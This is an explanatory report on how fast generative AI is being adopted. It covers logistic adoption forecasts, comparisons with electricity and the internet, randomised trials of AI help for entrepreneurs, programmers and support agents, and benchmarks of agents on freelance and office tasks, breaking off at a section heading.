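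*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) attributes differences in the start, speed and ceiling of adoption largely to profit. Parts of Iowa reached 10% adoption in 1936, and parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948, because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality and began where they could sell the most seed. Adoption was faster where farmers stood to gain more. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20% more almost everywhere, which meant 9 to 12 extra bushels an acre on land that had produced 60, but only 3 or 4 on land that had produced 20. The ceiling was close to 100% in most of the Corn Belt and 30 to 60% in the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, where hybrid seed did not pay on the poorer land.

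AcaWiki's *Hybrid corn* reports that the curves explained 98% or more of the variation. But Griliches drew them after most of the switch had happened, and fitting a curve to past adoption is much easier than forecasting it. He later described time in this model as "essentially exogenous", meaning that the curve rises simply because the years pass. Nothing in the formula responds to a price cut, a better product or a new law.

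Griliches also measured adoption by acreage, so a farmer who planted hybrids on a tenth of his land counted as a tenth of an adopter. Almost no farmer in Iowa planted all his corn with hybrids the first time. Microsoft's test counts a person as an AI user after a single visit, so it treats someone who tried AI once the same as someone who uses it regularly.

In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), the marketing scholar Frank Bass also explained why people adopt, distinguishing those who try a product independently from those who imitate earlier buyers. The chance that someone who has not yet adopted will do so in a given year is p + q × F, where p measures independent adoption, q measures imitation, and F is the fraction of eventual adopters who have already adopted. If p is zero, the result is the logistic curve. If p is large, the slow start disappears, a pattern that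 may fit a free chatbot better than seed corn.

### How little early figures reveal about the ceiling

While the share is small compared with the ceiling, the last factor in the growth formula is close to 1, so growth looks exponential whatever the ceiling is. Two curves with very different ceilings can therefore look nearly identical for years.

Microsoft's figures for AI use among people aged 15 to 64 show how large the problem is. The share was 16.3% in the second half of 2025 and 18.8% in the second quarter of 2026. In an announcement about Switzerland, Microsoft (2026) dated the first figure to the fourth quarter of 2025, which puts the two figures half a year apart.

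A logistic curve has a convenient property. If one divides the share by the distance that remains to the ceiling, the result grows by the same factor in every period. With a ceiling of 100%, this ratio was 16.3 / 83.7 = 0.195 at the first reading and 18.8 / 81.2 = 0.232 at the second, an increase by a factor of 1.189. There are nine more half-years until the end of 2030, which gives:

0.232 × 1.189^9 ≈ 1.10, and 1.10 / (1 + 1.10) ≈ 52%

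The same calculation with a ceiling of 60% gives about 44%. The table also includes a straight-line projection that rises by one percentage point a quarter, the most recent pace.

| Assumption | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve, 100% ceiling | 21.6% | 28.0% | 52% |
| Logistic curve, 60% ceiling | 21.5% | 27.3% | 44% |
| Straight line | 20.8% | 24.8% | 37% |

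At the end of 2026 the two logistic curves differ by about a tenth of a point, far less than the error in Microsoft's estimates. They separate only as they approach their midpoints, which the curve with the lower ceiling reaches in mid-2028 and the other in the autumn of 2030. The figures will therefore not show which ceiling is right until little of the forecast period is left.

If about four-fifths of working-age people live in the Global South, Microsoft's regional figures imply that roughly 70% of people worldwide have internet access and a little over half have basic digital skills. A 60% ceiling on adoption is therefore plausible for the next few years. It could rise later, because people can learn digital skills and governments can extend networks. Griliches made the same point about hybrid corn, whose ceiling was "not unique or constant" and could rise with better hybrids or a better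 market. Adoption in the United Arab Emirates has already passed 73%. In Singapore it rose from 60.9% to 63.4% and then to 64.3%. The smaller second increase could be an early sign of a ceiling or just one slow quarter.

### What the 2030 figures depend on

The choice of readings affects the projection even more than the choice between these two ceilings. With a 100% ceiling, the two half-year figures for 2025 (15.1% and 16.3%) lead to about 33% at the end of 2030, while the two quarterly figures for 2026 (17.8% and 18.8%) lead to about 44%. Because the published figures are rounded to one decimal place, the 52% could as easily be 51% or 54%.

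An error in the starting share of users would change the forecast most. If Microsoft undercounts users everywhere as much as it seems to in the United States, the curve with a 100% ceiling starts from about a third of working-age people in mid-2026 and reaches about 77% by the end of 2030. So it is uncertain whether most working-age people will use AI by then, but a large increase is likely under any of these assumptions.

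On Griliches's scale, a technology with a speed of 1.00 takes four years to go from 12% to 88% adoption. AI's speed in the main example is about 0.35, which means eleven and a half years. This is slower than in a typical country because the example uses a world curve, which combines countries at very different stages. In the second quarter of 2026, adoption in Thailand was 13.4%, according to RYT9, while in South Korea it was above 40%. National speeds also change abruptly. ifeng reported that Japan had the largest proportional rise that quarter, from 22.5% to 24.7%, or about a tenth in three months.

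These curves forecast how many people will visit a chatbot or a similar tool at least once in a period, not how many will have an agent carry out a project. They also leave out AI inside other products. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) explains that Microsoft's measure covers only selected websites and apps, not features built into office software or company systems, so someone could use AI in a word processor every day in 2030 and not be counted as a user.

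### Compared with the personal computer and the internet

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, is the best-known comparison with earlier technologies. It uses a survey of Americans modelled on the government surveys that had once asked about computers. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's launch, nearly 40% of adults under 65 used generative AI. The internet had reached about 20% two years after it opened to commercial traffic, as had the personal computer three years after IBM launched its first model in 1981.

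Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) drew on this work in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* to say that the internet took about five years to reach the level of adoption that AI reached in two. They added that computers took about 20 years from 1981 to reach most American homes, and that electricity reached farms more than 30 years after it reached cities.

One would expect AI to spread quickly at first, because people can try it for free on a device they already own. Buying the first IBM PC, which cost more than $1,500, was a serious commitment, whereas many of ChatGPT's early users were only curious. The starting dates used to compare technologies are also debatable, because researchers had used the internet for decades before it opened to business. Bick, Blandin and Deming found much less difference at work, where AI spread about as fast as the personal computer had and assisted at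 most about 5% of working hours.

The comparison with earlier technologies is strong evidence that AI can reach people quickly, but weak evidence about how soon it will change what they get done. Electricity took much longer to change what people got done than to reach them.

### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in London and New York in 1882. The economic historian Paul David wrote in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took roughly another two decades to supply half. Manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s.

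Part of the delay came from factory design. A steam engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. At first, owners who bought an electric motor often put it in the engine's place and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping a whole floor. These changes usually required a new factory, and few owners would demolish an old one that still made money.

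David linked about half of the speed-up in productivity growth in the 1920s to the spread of these motors. He offered this history to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity by 1990, and many people now apply it to AI. A company that uses a chatbot to write the same reports faster resembles the owner who replaced only the engine. The comparison fails in one respect, because a company can replace software far more cheaply than a building. Jobs, departments and contracts are harder to replace than software, and nobody has measured whether they last as long as factory buildings.

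Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson model this kind of delay in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). They argue that a new general-purpose technology needs a lot of investment that statisticians do not count, such as retraining staff, cleaning up data and redesigning procedures. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. If ten of them spend a year rebuilding its procedures around AI, output falls from $10 million to $9 million while hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The new procedures are valuable, but they do not appear in the accounts. If output later rises to $12 million, measured productivity jumps, although part of the gain is a return on the earlier investment. On a graph, the dip and the later rise look like a J.

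The three economists estimated that counting such hidden investment tied to computer hardware and software would have put American productivity almost 16% above the official level by the end of 2017. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), Kristina McElheran and colleagues found that American manufacturers that adopted AI, mostly before ChatGPT existed, actually did become less productive in the short run, and the drop was larger at older firms.

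The J-curve is easy to misuse because weak productivity figures fit equally well with firms investing for later gains and with AI not helping them much. If the first explanation is right, firms should be reorganising their work or training staff now. If they are doing neither, there is no hidden investment that could raise productivity later.

### Faster arrival, unequal use

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers 15 technologies in 166 countries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies arrived sooner after invention. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), by Comin and Martí Mestieri, compares rich and poor countries over two centuries. The delay before a technology arrived became more similar between the two groups, but how much people used it after it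 arrived became less similar. In the paper's model, these two changes together account for about 80% of the widening of the income gap since 1820.

AI fits the first half of that pattern well, since a new chatbot can launch in most countries within days. There are signs of the second half too. Appel and colleagues divided each country's share of Claude conversations by its share of the world's working-age people. Singapore scored about 4.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2, so the average working-age person in Singapore used Claude about 23 times as much as one in Nigeria. The gap is far smaller in Microsoft's count of users, where people in the Global North are less than twice as likely to use AI as people in the Global South. People in poorer countries may prefer free rivals to Claude, so the gap in how heavily people use AI overall is probably smaller than 23-fold.

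The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* reports that countries differ sharply in how well they turn access to AI into productivity and jobs. The obstacles include weak management and institutions as well as poor electricity and internet connections. It recommends that developing countries adapt cheap AI for specific tasks to local languages and needs. Corn breeders similarly developed hybrids for each district, and the South got good ones about a decade after the Corn Belt.

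### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest argument that AI will spread slowly. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people and institutions stayed in control. They separate four steps: researchers invent a method, such as a better language model; companies build products with it; some people and firms begin to use the products; and organisations and laws change so that everyone can get the full benefit. Progress in the laboratory speeds up the first step, but each later step has its own limits.

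Safety is one such limit. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool built by the health software company Epic to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors a large number of false alarms. After such experiences, hospitals have good reason to test new systems slowly and on real patients. Narayanan and Kapoor also found that organisations making predictions about people, for example in criminal justice, still mostly used simple statistical methods that were decades old. Better methods had existed for years, so something other than capability was holding these organisations back.

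They also questioned the comparison with the personal computer because it leaves out how much people use AI and how little it costs to start using it. In a later paper with Justin Curl, *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, they gave an example of how making a task cheaper can fail to make the whole service cheaper. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write documents at almost no cost, both may file more of them, and a human judge still has to decide the case.

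Some evidence from an AI company supports them. Appel and colleagues found that businesses seemed to care more about what Claude could do than about small differences in cost, and that complex tasks required a lot of information about the firm. This information is often scattered across old systems or known only to employees, and gathering it can require expensive reorganisation. Appel and colleagues consider this a possible *bottleneck*, an input that stays scarce and limits output when others become abundant.

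Many AI researchers also seem to expect a long delay between invention and use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires deployment, was 2116. These dates are weak evidence, because the previous survey put full automation in 2164 and changes of wording alone can move such answers by ten to fifteen years.

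The argument applies mainly to organisations. A person with an idea for a story or a simple app doesn't need a committee's approval, but someone who wants to open a clinic, build a house or sell a medical device faces most of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

Critics reply that AI differs from earlier technologies in ways that make them a weaker guide to its spread. Electricity companies had to run wires to every building, while AI runs on phones, computers and networks that billions of people already have. Users can give it instructions in ordinary language. When a developer improves a model, users can get the better version the same day without installing or learning anything, whereas a factory owner in 1900 had to buy every new motor.

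AI may also help people adopt it. In the past, new technologies spread faster where skilled workers could work out how to use them. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with observing that AI could do part of this work. A small firm with no programmers could ask an agent to connect its booking system to its accounts and write instructions for the staff. Dwarkesh Patel relies on the same idea when he argues that AI should be easier to take on than a new employee.

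How much this helps depends on which steps cause the delay. Suppose a hospital needs four months to install a system, three to clean up its records and five to test and approve the system. If AI cuts the time for the first two steps by 90%, the total falls from 12 months to 5.7, of which five are testing and approval. AI could shorten those too, for example by preparing the documents, but it cannot make patients recover or relapse faster in a trial, and the hospital will probably still want a person to be responsible for the decision.

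Programming shows how fast AI can spread when it needs few approvals. Pull requests linked to AI agents on GitHub grew about 28-fold in the ten months to March 2026. Total activity grew much more slowly over roughly the same period. Microsoft reports that programmers uploaded code 380 million times in the first quarter of 2026, 78% more than a year earlier, and created 45% more projects.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It argued that many professionals already use chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve. They do, but this mostly helps with tasks that one person controls. A doctor can privately ask a chatbot for a second opinion, but cannot let it prescribe drugs.

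The two sides have since narrowed their disagreement. In November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and members of the AI Futures Project wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology as long as it is far from matching the best humans at every task, and that a system that did match them would not be normal if companies built and deployed it within the next decade. They still disagree, mainly about how soon such a system will arrive.

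In 2026 Dario Amodei, who expects cheap and widely available AI within a few years, conceded that diffusion takes time even for a product as easy to install as Claude Code. Bill Gates, by contrast, rejected the personal computer and the internet as guides to AI's effects on society in his December letter to Congress. Amodei's example involves delays of months, though, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades. In 2030, a company that adopts new AI a year late will be using the AI of 2029, but a hospital system that needs ten years will still be adopting the AI of 2026.

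## Controlled experiments: does access to AI help people carry out ideas?

Adoption figures can't show whether AI helps people finish what they start, because people who choose to use AI differ from those who don't. An ambitious shop owner may use AI more and also work longer hours. Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding at random who gets access. If enough people take part, the two groups will start out similar, and any later difference in their results probably comes from the AI.

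### Entrepreneurs

A trial in Kenya comes close to the situation Altman describes, because running a small business means having ideas, choosing among them and acting on them. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues recruited 640 business owners in trades such as food, farming and car washing, four in five of whom had never used generative AI. From May to November 2023, half could send questions over WhatsApp to a business adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The other half got an online training guide.

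On average, the adviser made no measurable difference to revenue or profit. But among owners whose businesses were in the weaker half before the trial, those with AI did nearly 10% worse than those without, while in the stronger half, those with AI did about 15% better. The gain for the stronger half is less certain than the difference between the two halves.

Both halves asked similar questions and got similar advice, the researchers write in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). Weaker owners more often acted on generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which raised costs or lowered margins without bringing in enough customers. Stronger owners picked suggestions that suited their business. One rented out gaming accessories at a cybercafe, and another sold cold drinks to people waiting at a car wash. The researchers attribute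 the difference to judgment, which is plausible, but they did not assign judgment at random, and stronger businesses may also have had more money to experiment.

A later trial tested whether it helps founders to learn how other firms use AI. For *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning worked with 515 start-ups, all of which got access to frontier models, usage credits and technical training. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, a randomly chosen group also studied cases of firms that had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

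The start-ups that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI than the others and completed 12% more tasks. They were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high. They sought about 40% less outside investment and no more staff. One of them built an AI system that checked compliance and priced bids, and went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme without hiring anyone technical.

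The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, so the average is a poor guide to how a typical start-up did. Suppose nine start-ups earn $1,000 each and one earns $11,000. If that one earns $29,000 instead, average revenue is 1.9 times as high, although the other nine have gained nothing. The top tenth are the firms that ended up with the most revenue, and they may not have been the strongest at the start.

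Both groups had AI, so the trial measures the value of knowing where to use it, not the value of access. The trial is still encouraging for the prediction about 2030, because case studies cost little to share. *The Mapping Problem*, a commentary on the paper, notes that Kim and colleagues do not know whether the gains will last or extend to established firms.

### From a promising idea to a finished project

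AI can help people produce ideas that look good. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble worked on real product problems, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Those who worked alone with AI did as well as pairs without it. However, this result is about product proposals, and even a good proposal can fail when someone carries it out.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how often that happens in AI research. They gave each of 43 experienced researchers a project idea without revealing whether it came from a human expert or an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments, and each then wrote a short paper. Reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, scored the finished projects from 1 to 10. Other experts had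 already scored the same ideas as written proposals.

| Average score | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

AI ideas scored higher than human ideas as proposals, but their scores fell significantly more on all four measures once the ideas were carried out. The human ideas ended up scoring higher, but there were so few projects that the difference could be due to chance.

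The main reason for the fall seems to be that people judge a proposal assuming it will work. Once the experiments had been run, reviewers could see when a method barely improved on a simpler one, cost too much to run, or lacked a proper comparison. AI ideas also tended to include impractical plans, such as hiring native speakers to rate a model's answers, which the researchers replaced with cheaper automatic tests. Six AI ideas lost a human evaluation this way, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

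All the ideas were about ways of wording instructions to language models, and newer AI systems may produce better ideas. The trial also tested ideas that came entirely from AI, whereas Altman's prediction is about people who bring their own. More generally, an idea's scores before and after it was carried out were only weakly related in most cases. If even experts can't tell which ideas will succeed, making ideas easier to carry out would be valuable in itself, because people could try several instead of committing to one.

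The people in that trial already had the skills to do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with novices in a physical laboratory. Access to AI did not help more of them complete the main sequence of tasks, although so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed an effect. The novices with AI did get further through the procedures, and they grew cells in less time and with fewer attempts.

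Novices gained much more on biology tasks that they could do entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI got over 17% of the answers right, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. Laboratory work also takes practical know-how that is hard to put into words, as does carrying out many other ideas that involve physical materials.

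### Tasks where beginners gain most

On short, well-defined tasks, AI usually helps the weakest performers most. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarises three influential studies that found this pattern, by Noy and Zhang, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, and by Cui and colleagues. All three used AI tools from 2023 or earlier. Some of the results are in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 1 SD moves an average person past about a third of the group.

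| Study | Participants | Average effect of AI | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | 444 professionals doing writing tasks | Quality up 0.45 SD, time down 0.83 SD | Weaker writers |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 758 management consultants | 12% more tasks, done 25% faster | Weaker half (up 43%, compared with 17% for the stronger half) |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 software developers | 26% more tasks | Less experienced developers |

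The consultants' results apply to tasks that AI was good at. On tasks beyond its abilities, using it could make their work worse.

Cruces and colleagues also ran their own trial, with 1,174 Argentine adults in late 2025. Participants used several documents to work out what was going wrong in a fictional business, then wrote to their boss with a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released that April. Access raised scores by 1.24 SD among people with little or no education beyond secondary school and by 0.83 SD among the more educated. The gap in scores between the two education groups fell by three-quarters, from 0.55 SD to 0.14 SD.

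When participants then answered questions about the same problem without AI, those who had used it did no worse than the others. The less educated did slightly better than similar people who had never had the assistant. But they were again behind the more educated, by 0.20 SD, which suggests that their skills had changed much less than what they could produce with help.

The best-known study in customer support, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, followed a staged rollout of an AI assistant to 5,172 agents instead of assigning access at random. Agents with access resolved 15% more issues an hour on average, and novices and less skilled agents resolved about a third more. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in early 2024, with 5,940 agents who had been in the job for less than a year. The AI assistant in that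 trial suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it.

The gains at Alibaba were much smaller. Access to the assistant cut the average chat by 1.1%, or about five seconds, and raised customers' ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The effects were small partly because agents used the suggestions in fewer than a third of their chats. Using the suggestions had estimated effects about four times as large as just having access. Even so, customers were as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days. Weaker agents gained most, while the top fifth got lower ratings and more repeat contacts. These top agents took longer to return to each customer, so Ni and colleagues suspect that the tool disrupted their routine of handling several chats at once.

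### Experienced programmers

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, found an even clearer case of AI slowing people down. From February to June 2025, it paid 16 experienced developers to work on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In contrast, Cui and colleagues found gains in a much larger sample that included many less-experienced developers.

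METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 others. The following February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers now took 18% less time on tasks with AI (anywhere from 38% less to 9% more) and the others took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include no effect. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time.

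These estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they did not submit some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. It considers a speedup likely by early 2026 but treats its data as very weak evidence of how large the speedup is.

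People's own estimates are far higher than the trial results. In a May 2026 survey by METR, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, and median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4-fold to twofold. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group, perhaps because they knew that people had overestimated AI's benefits before. The true effect for experienced programmers in 2026 could lie almost anywhere between the trial results and the survey answers.

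### When AI narrows differences and when it widens them

AI tends to narrow differences in performance when people can use its output almost as it is. For example, a weak writer can send a good letter by using an AI draft. When people have to decide what to ask for, which suggestions to trust and how to fit them to their situation, those who were already good at this can gain more. In a university debating competition that Cruces and colleagues cite, the stronger debaters benefited most from AI.

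Cruces and colleagues point to a model by Benzell and Myers in which AI's effect on inequality also depends on whether the same people are good at every part of a job, and on which parts AI can do. Suppose, for example, that a job has two parts, producing suggestions and choosing among them, and that a worker's output is the sum of their scores on the two. AI scores 7 at producing suggestions.

If Ann scores 8 at both producing suggestions and choosing among them, and Ben scores 3 at both, an AI system that produces suggestions at level 7 raises Ben's total from 6 to 10 and leaves Ann's at 16. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. If Carla scores 3 at producing suggestions and 8 at choosing, while David scores 8 and 3, both start with a total of 11. The same AI system raises Carla's total to 15 and leaves David's at 11, which opens a gap of 4. If a later system can also choose at level 7,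 David's total rises to 15 and the gap closes.

Better AI could therefore widen differences for a while and then narrow them. For entrepreneurs, this depends on AI learning to choose well for a particular business, which would require much more information about that business than the Kenyan adviser had. The example also assumes that no one uses AI where it makes them worse off. But the weaker Kenyan owners lost money, so bad advice, or good advice in the wrong place, can leave people worse off than they would have been without it.

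### Trials with agents

Few randomised trials have tested agents, which do the work themselves instead of giving advice. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) had 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. It compared a coding agent that edited the students' files directly with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so that students had to write the code themselves. Both used GPT-4.1.

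Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, and novices did as well as experts. But the agent group scored much lower on questions about how their own code worked. When they then had to add features without the agent, they did slightly better than the chatbot group, but only because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

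The first result is good news for someone with an idea for an app, because a lack of training no longer determined how well the page worked. The second result matters less if the agent is always available to make changes, but when the agent can't find its own mistake, the user may not be able to find it either.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied an agent at Alibaba that handled standard customer chats by itself while a worker supervised. The trial ran for 17 days in August 2024 with 647 workers. Chats became shorter and repeat contacts changed little, but ratings fell substantially for the chats the agent could take on, which were fewer than 10% of the total. Workers could usually rescue a chat if the agent met a technical problem it could not solve. They did much worse, and put in less effort, when they took over only after the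 customer had become frustrated. But they gave more attention to the customers they served themselves, so overall quality barely changed.

Two registered trials are designed to test more directly whether agents help people carry out their own ideas. *AI Agents and Entrepreneurial Performance* is a plan to give some founder teams full agents and others only basic AI help during a two-day hackathon. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work* describes a comparison, scheduled for February 2026, of ways to design and govern agents in a large company. Their registry entries give the designs but no results. The agents in the completed trials were also far weaker than those on sale in late 2026, which can often do a day's programming or more.

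### More output, but more alike

AI can make each person more productive while making their work less distinctive. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. They made 11,024 ads. Independent raters judged the ads, which also ran on the social network X and were seen about five million times.

Teams with an AI agent produced 50% more ads per worker and wrote better text, while teams of two people made better images. Ads with better text got more clicks, and ads with better images cost less per click. The ads from teams with AI also resembled one another more. People who delegated more to the agent tended to produce more similar ads, but this is a correlation, because Ju did not assign how much they delegated.

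An advertiser can benefit from a better ad even if it resembles others, but if every advertiser uses the same few models, similar ads may do less to help any of them stand out. The same could happen with novels, games or business plans. However, the trial may overstate how similar people's work becomes when they start from their own ideas, because the ads were short and everyone had the same task.

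### Short trials and old models

Most of these trials were short. The Argentine task took about 20 minutes, the trials at Alibaba lasted weeks, and even the Kenyan one covered only about six months. Businesses often take longer than that to succeed or fail. Researchers also tend to choose tasks that are quick to finish and easy to score. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) notes that programming studies in which developers bring their own work are more realistic but much smaller, with 16 participants in one and 19 in another.

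The results are also difficult to compare. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different measures in studies of AI coding assistants, while a typical study used five. They conclude that the assistants can support productivity, but that the evidence does not allow a simple answer for every setting.

By the end of 2026, most of the models in these trials were more than a year old and some about four, so newer ones may help more. Some evidence on this comes from a natural experiment in June 2026, when an American export control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on a programming benchmark. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 of these developers. The share of their proposed code changes that became part of a project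 within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5, with an interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher.

This is weak evidence that better models make no difference. In a sample that Hua checked, developers had approved 95% of the changes themselves, and over 90% of changes went through within a week even before Fable 5 came out. The measure had little room to improve, and it would not show whether a model let people attempt harder projects. The study also compares two strong models, so it does not measure the value of having AI at all.

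Trials also compare people who have AI with people who don't, but by 2030 nearly everyone may have it. If one car wash attracts customers by selling cold drinks, part of its gain may come from the car wash across the street. Once both sell drinks, that part of the gain disappears, though customers can still buy drinks. Other benefits could grow as more people use AI, because firms can copy each other's best uses of it, as the start-ups did with their case studies. Measuring either effect would require giving AI to some whole towns or industries and not to others.

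## Tests of agents and robots, and records of what people make with them

The experiments so far mostly gave people an adviser or an assistant. Someone without the skills to carry out an idea needs an agent that can deliver finished work that other people will accept. Researchers test whether agents can do this by giving them jobs that professionals have already done and comparing the results.

### Freelance projects, office tasks and code

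One of the hardest tests is the Remote Labor Index, created by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and is worth $200, according to Scale AI. An agent gets the client's brief and files, such as a voice recording for a one-minute animated advertisement it has to make. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects where they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

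When the index came out in late 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects successfully. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Fable 5 failed about five projects in six even though each agent could use over 30 professional applications for up to 24 hours, while a second agent criticised its work and sent it back for revision.

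At that rate, 100 projects would produce about 16 acceptable results. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, so the 100 would cost at most $15,000, or up to $950 per acceptable result. The professionals' work was worth just under $600 per project on average. The actual cost per acceptable result was probably lower than $950, because many projects didn't use the whole budget, but a client would also have to pick out the acceptable results from the 100.

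Flaws in AI-made work can be difficult to find. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it delivered was crude and misshapen. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the files and inspected them as a client would. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human evaluators did. A customer who can't use 3D software could easily accept flawed work too.

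Scores are far higher on GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors, than on the Remote Labor Index. Experienced professionals write the tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or building a spreadsheet, and other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 won or tied 83% of these comparisons. The kind of work probably explains the gap. GDPval consists largely of documents, slides and spreadsheets, while the Remote Labor Index has many projects in design, video and 3D modelling. The scoring rule doesn't explain it, because both tests count ties in the AI's favour.

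In both tests, somebody has already decided what to make and gathered the files. Someone with only a rough idea would have to write the brief first. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI that scores better to be more useful, but argue that a high score doesn't show that AI can do a whole job, because the tasks are too self-contained.

Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark grades whether a code change is good enough for a working project. On the hardest part of the first version, Fable 5 scored 29.3%, Opus 4.8 13.4% and GPT-5.5 5.7%, according to Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained*. FrontierCode 2.0, from October 2026, grades whether the project's maintainer would merge the change. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives Fable 5.2 the highest score in its comparison, 49.1%. The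 two versions are different tests, so their scores don't show a trend.

The best model also depends on the task. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design and law, but found it bad at software engineering. They chose fields where frontier models should matter most, because many other tasks already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2. Their benchmark is therefore more useful to a chip company than to someone planning a café.

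### Epoch AI's own work as a test

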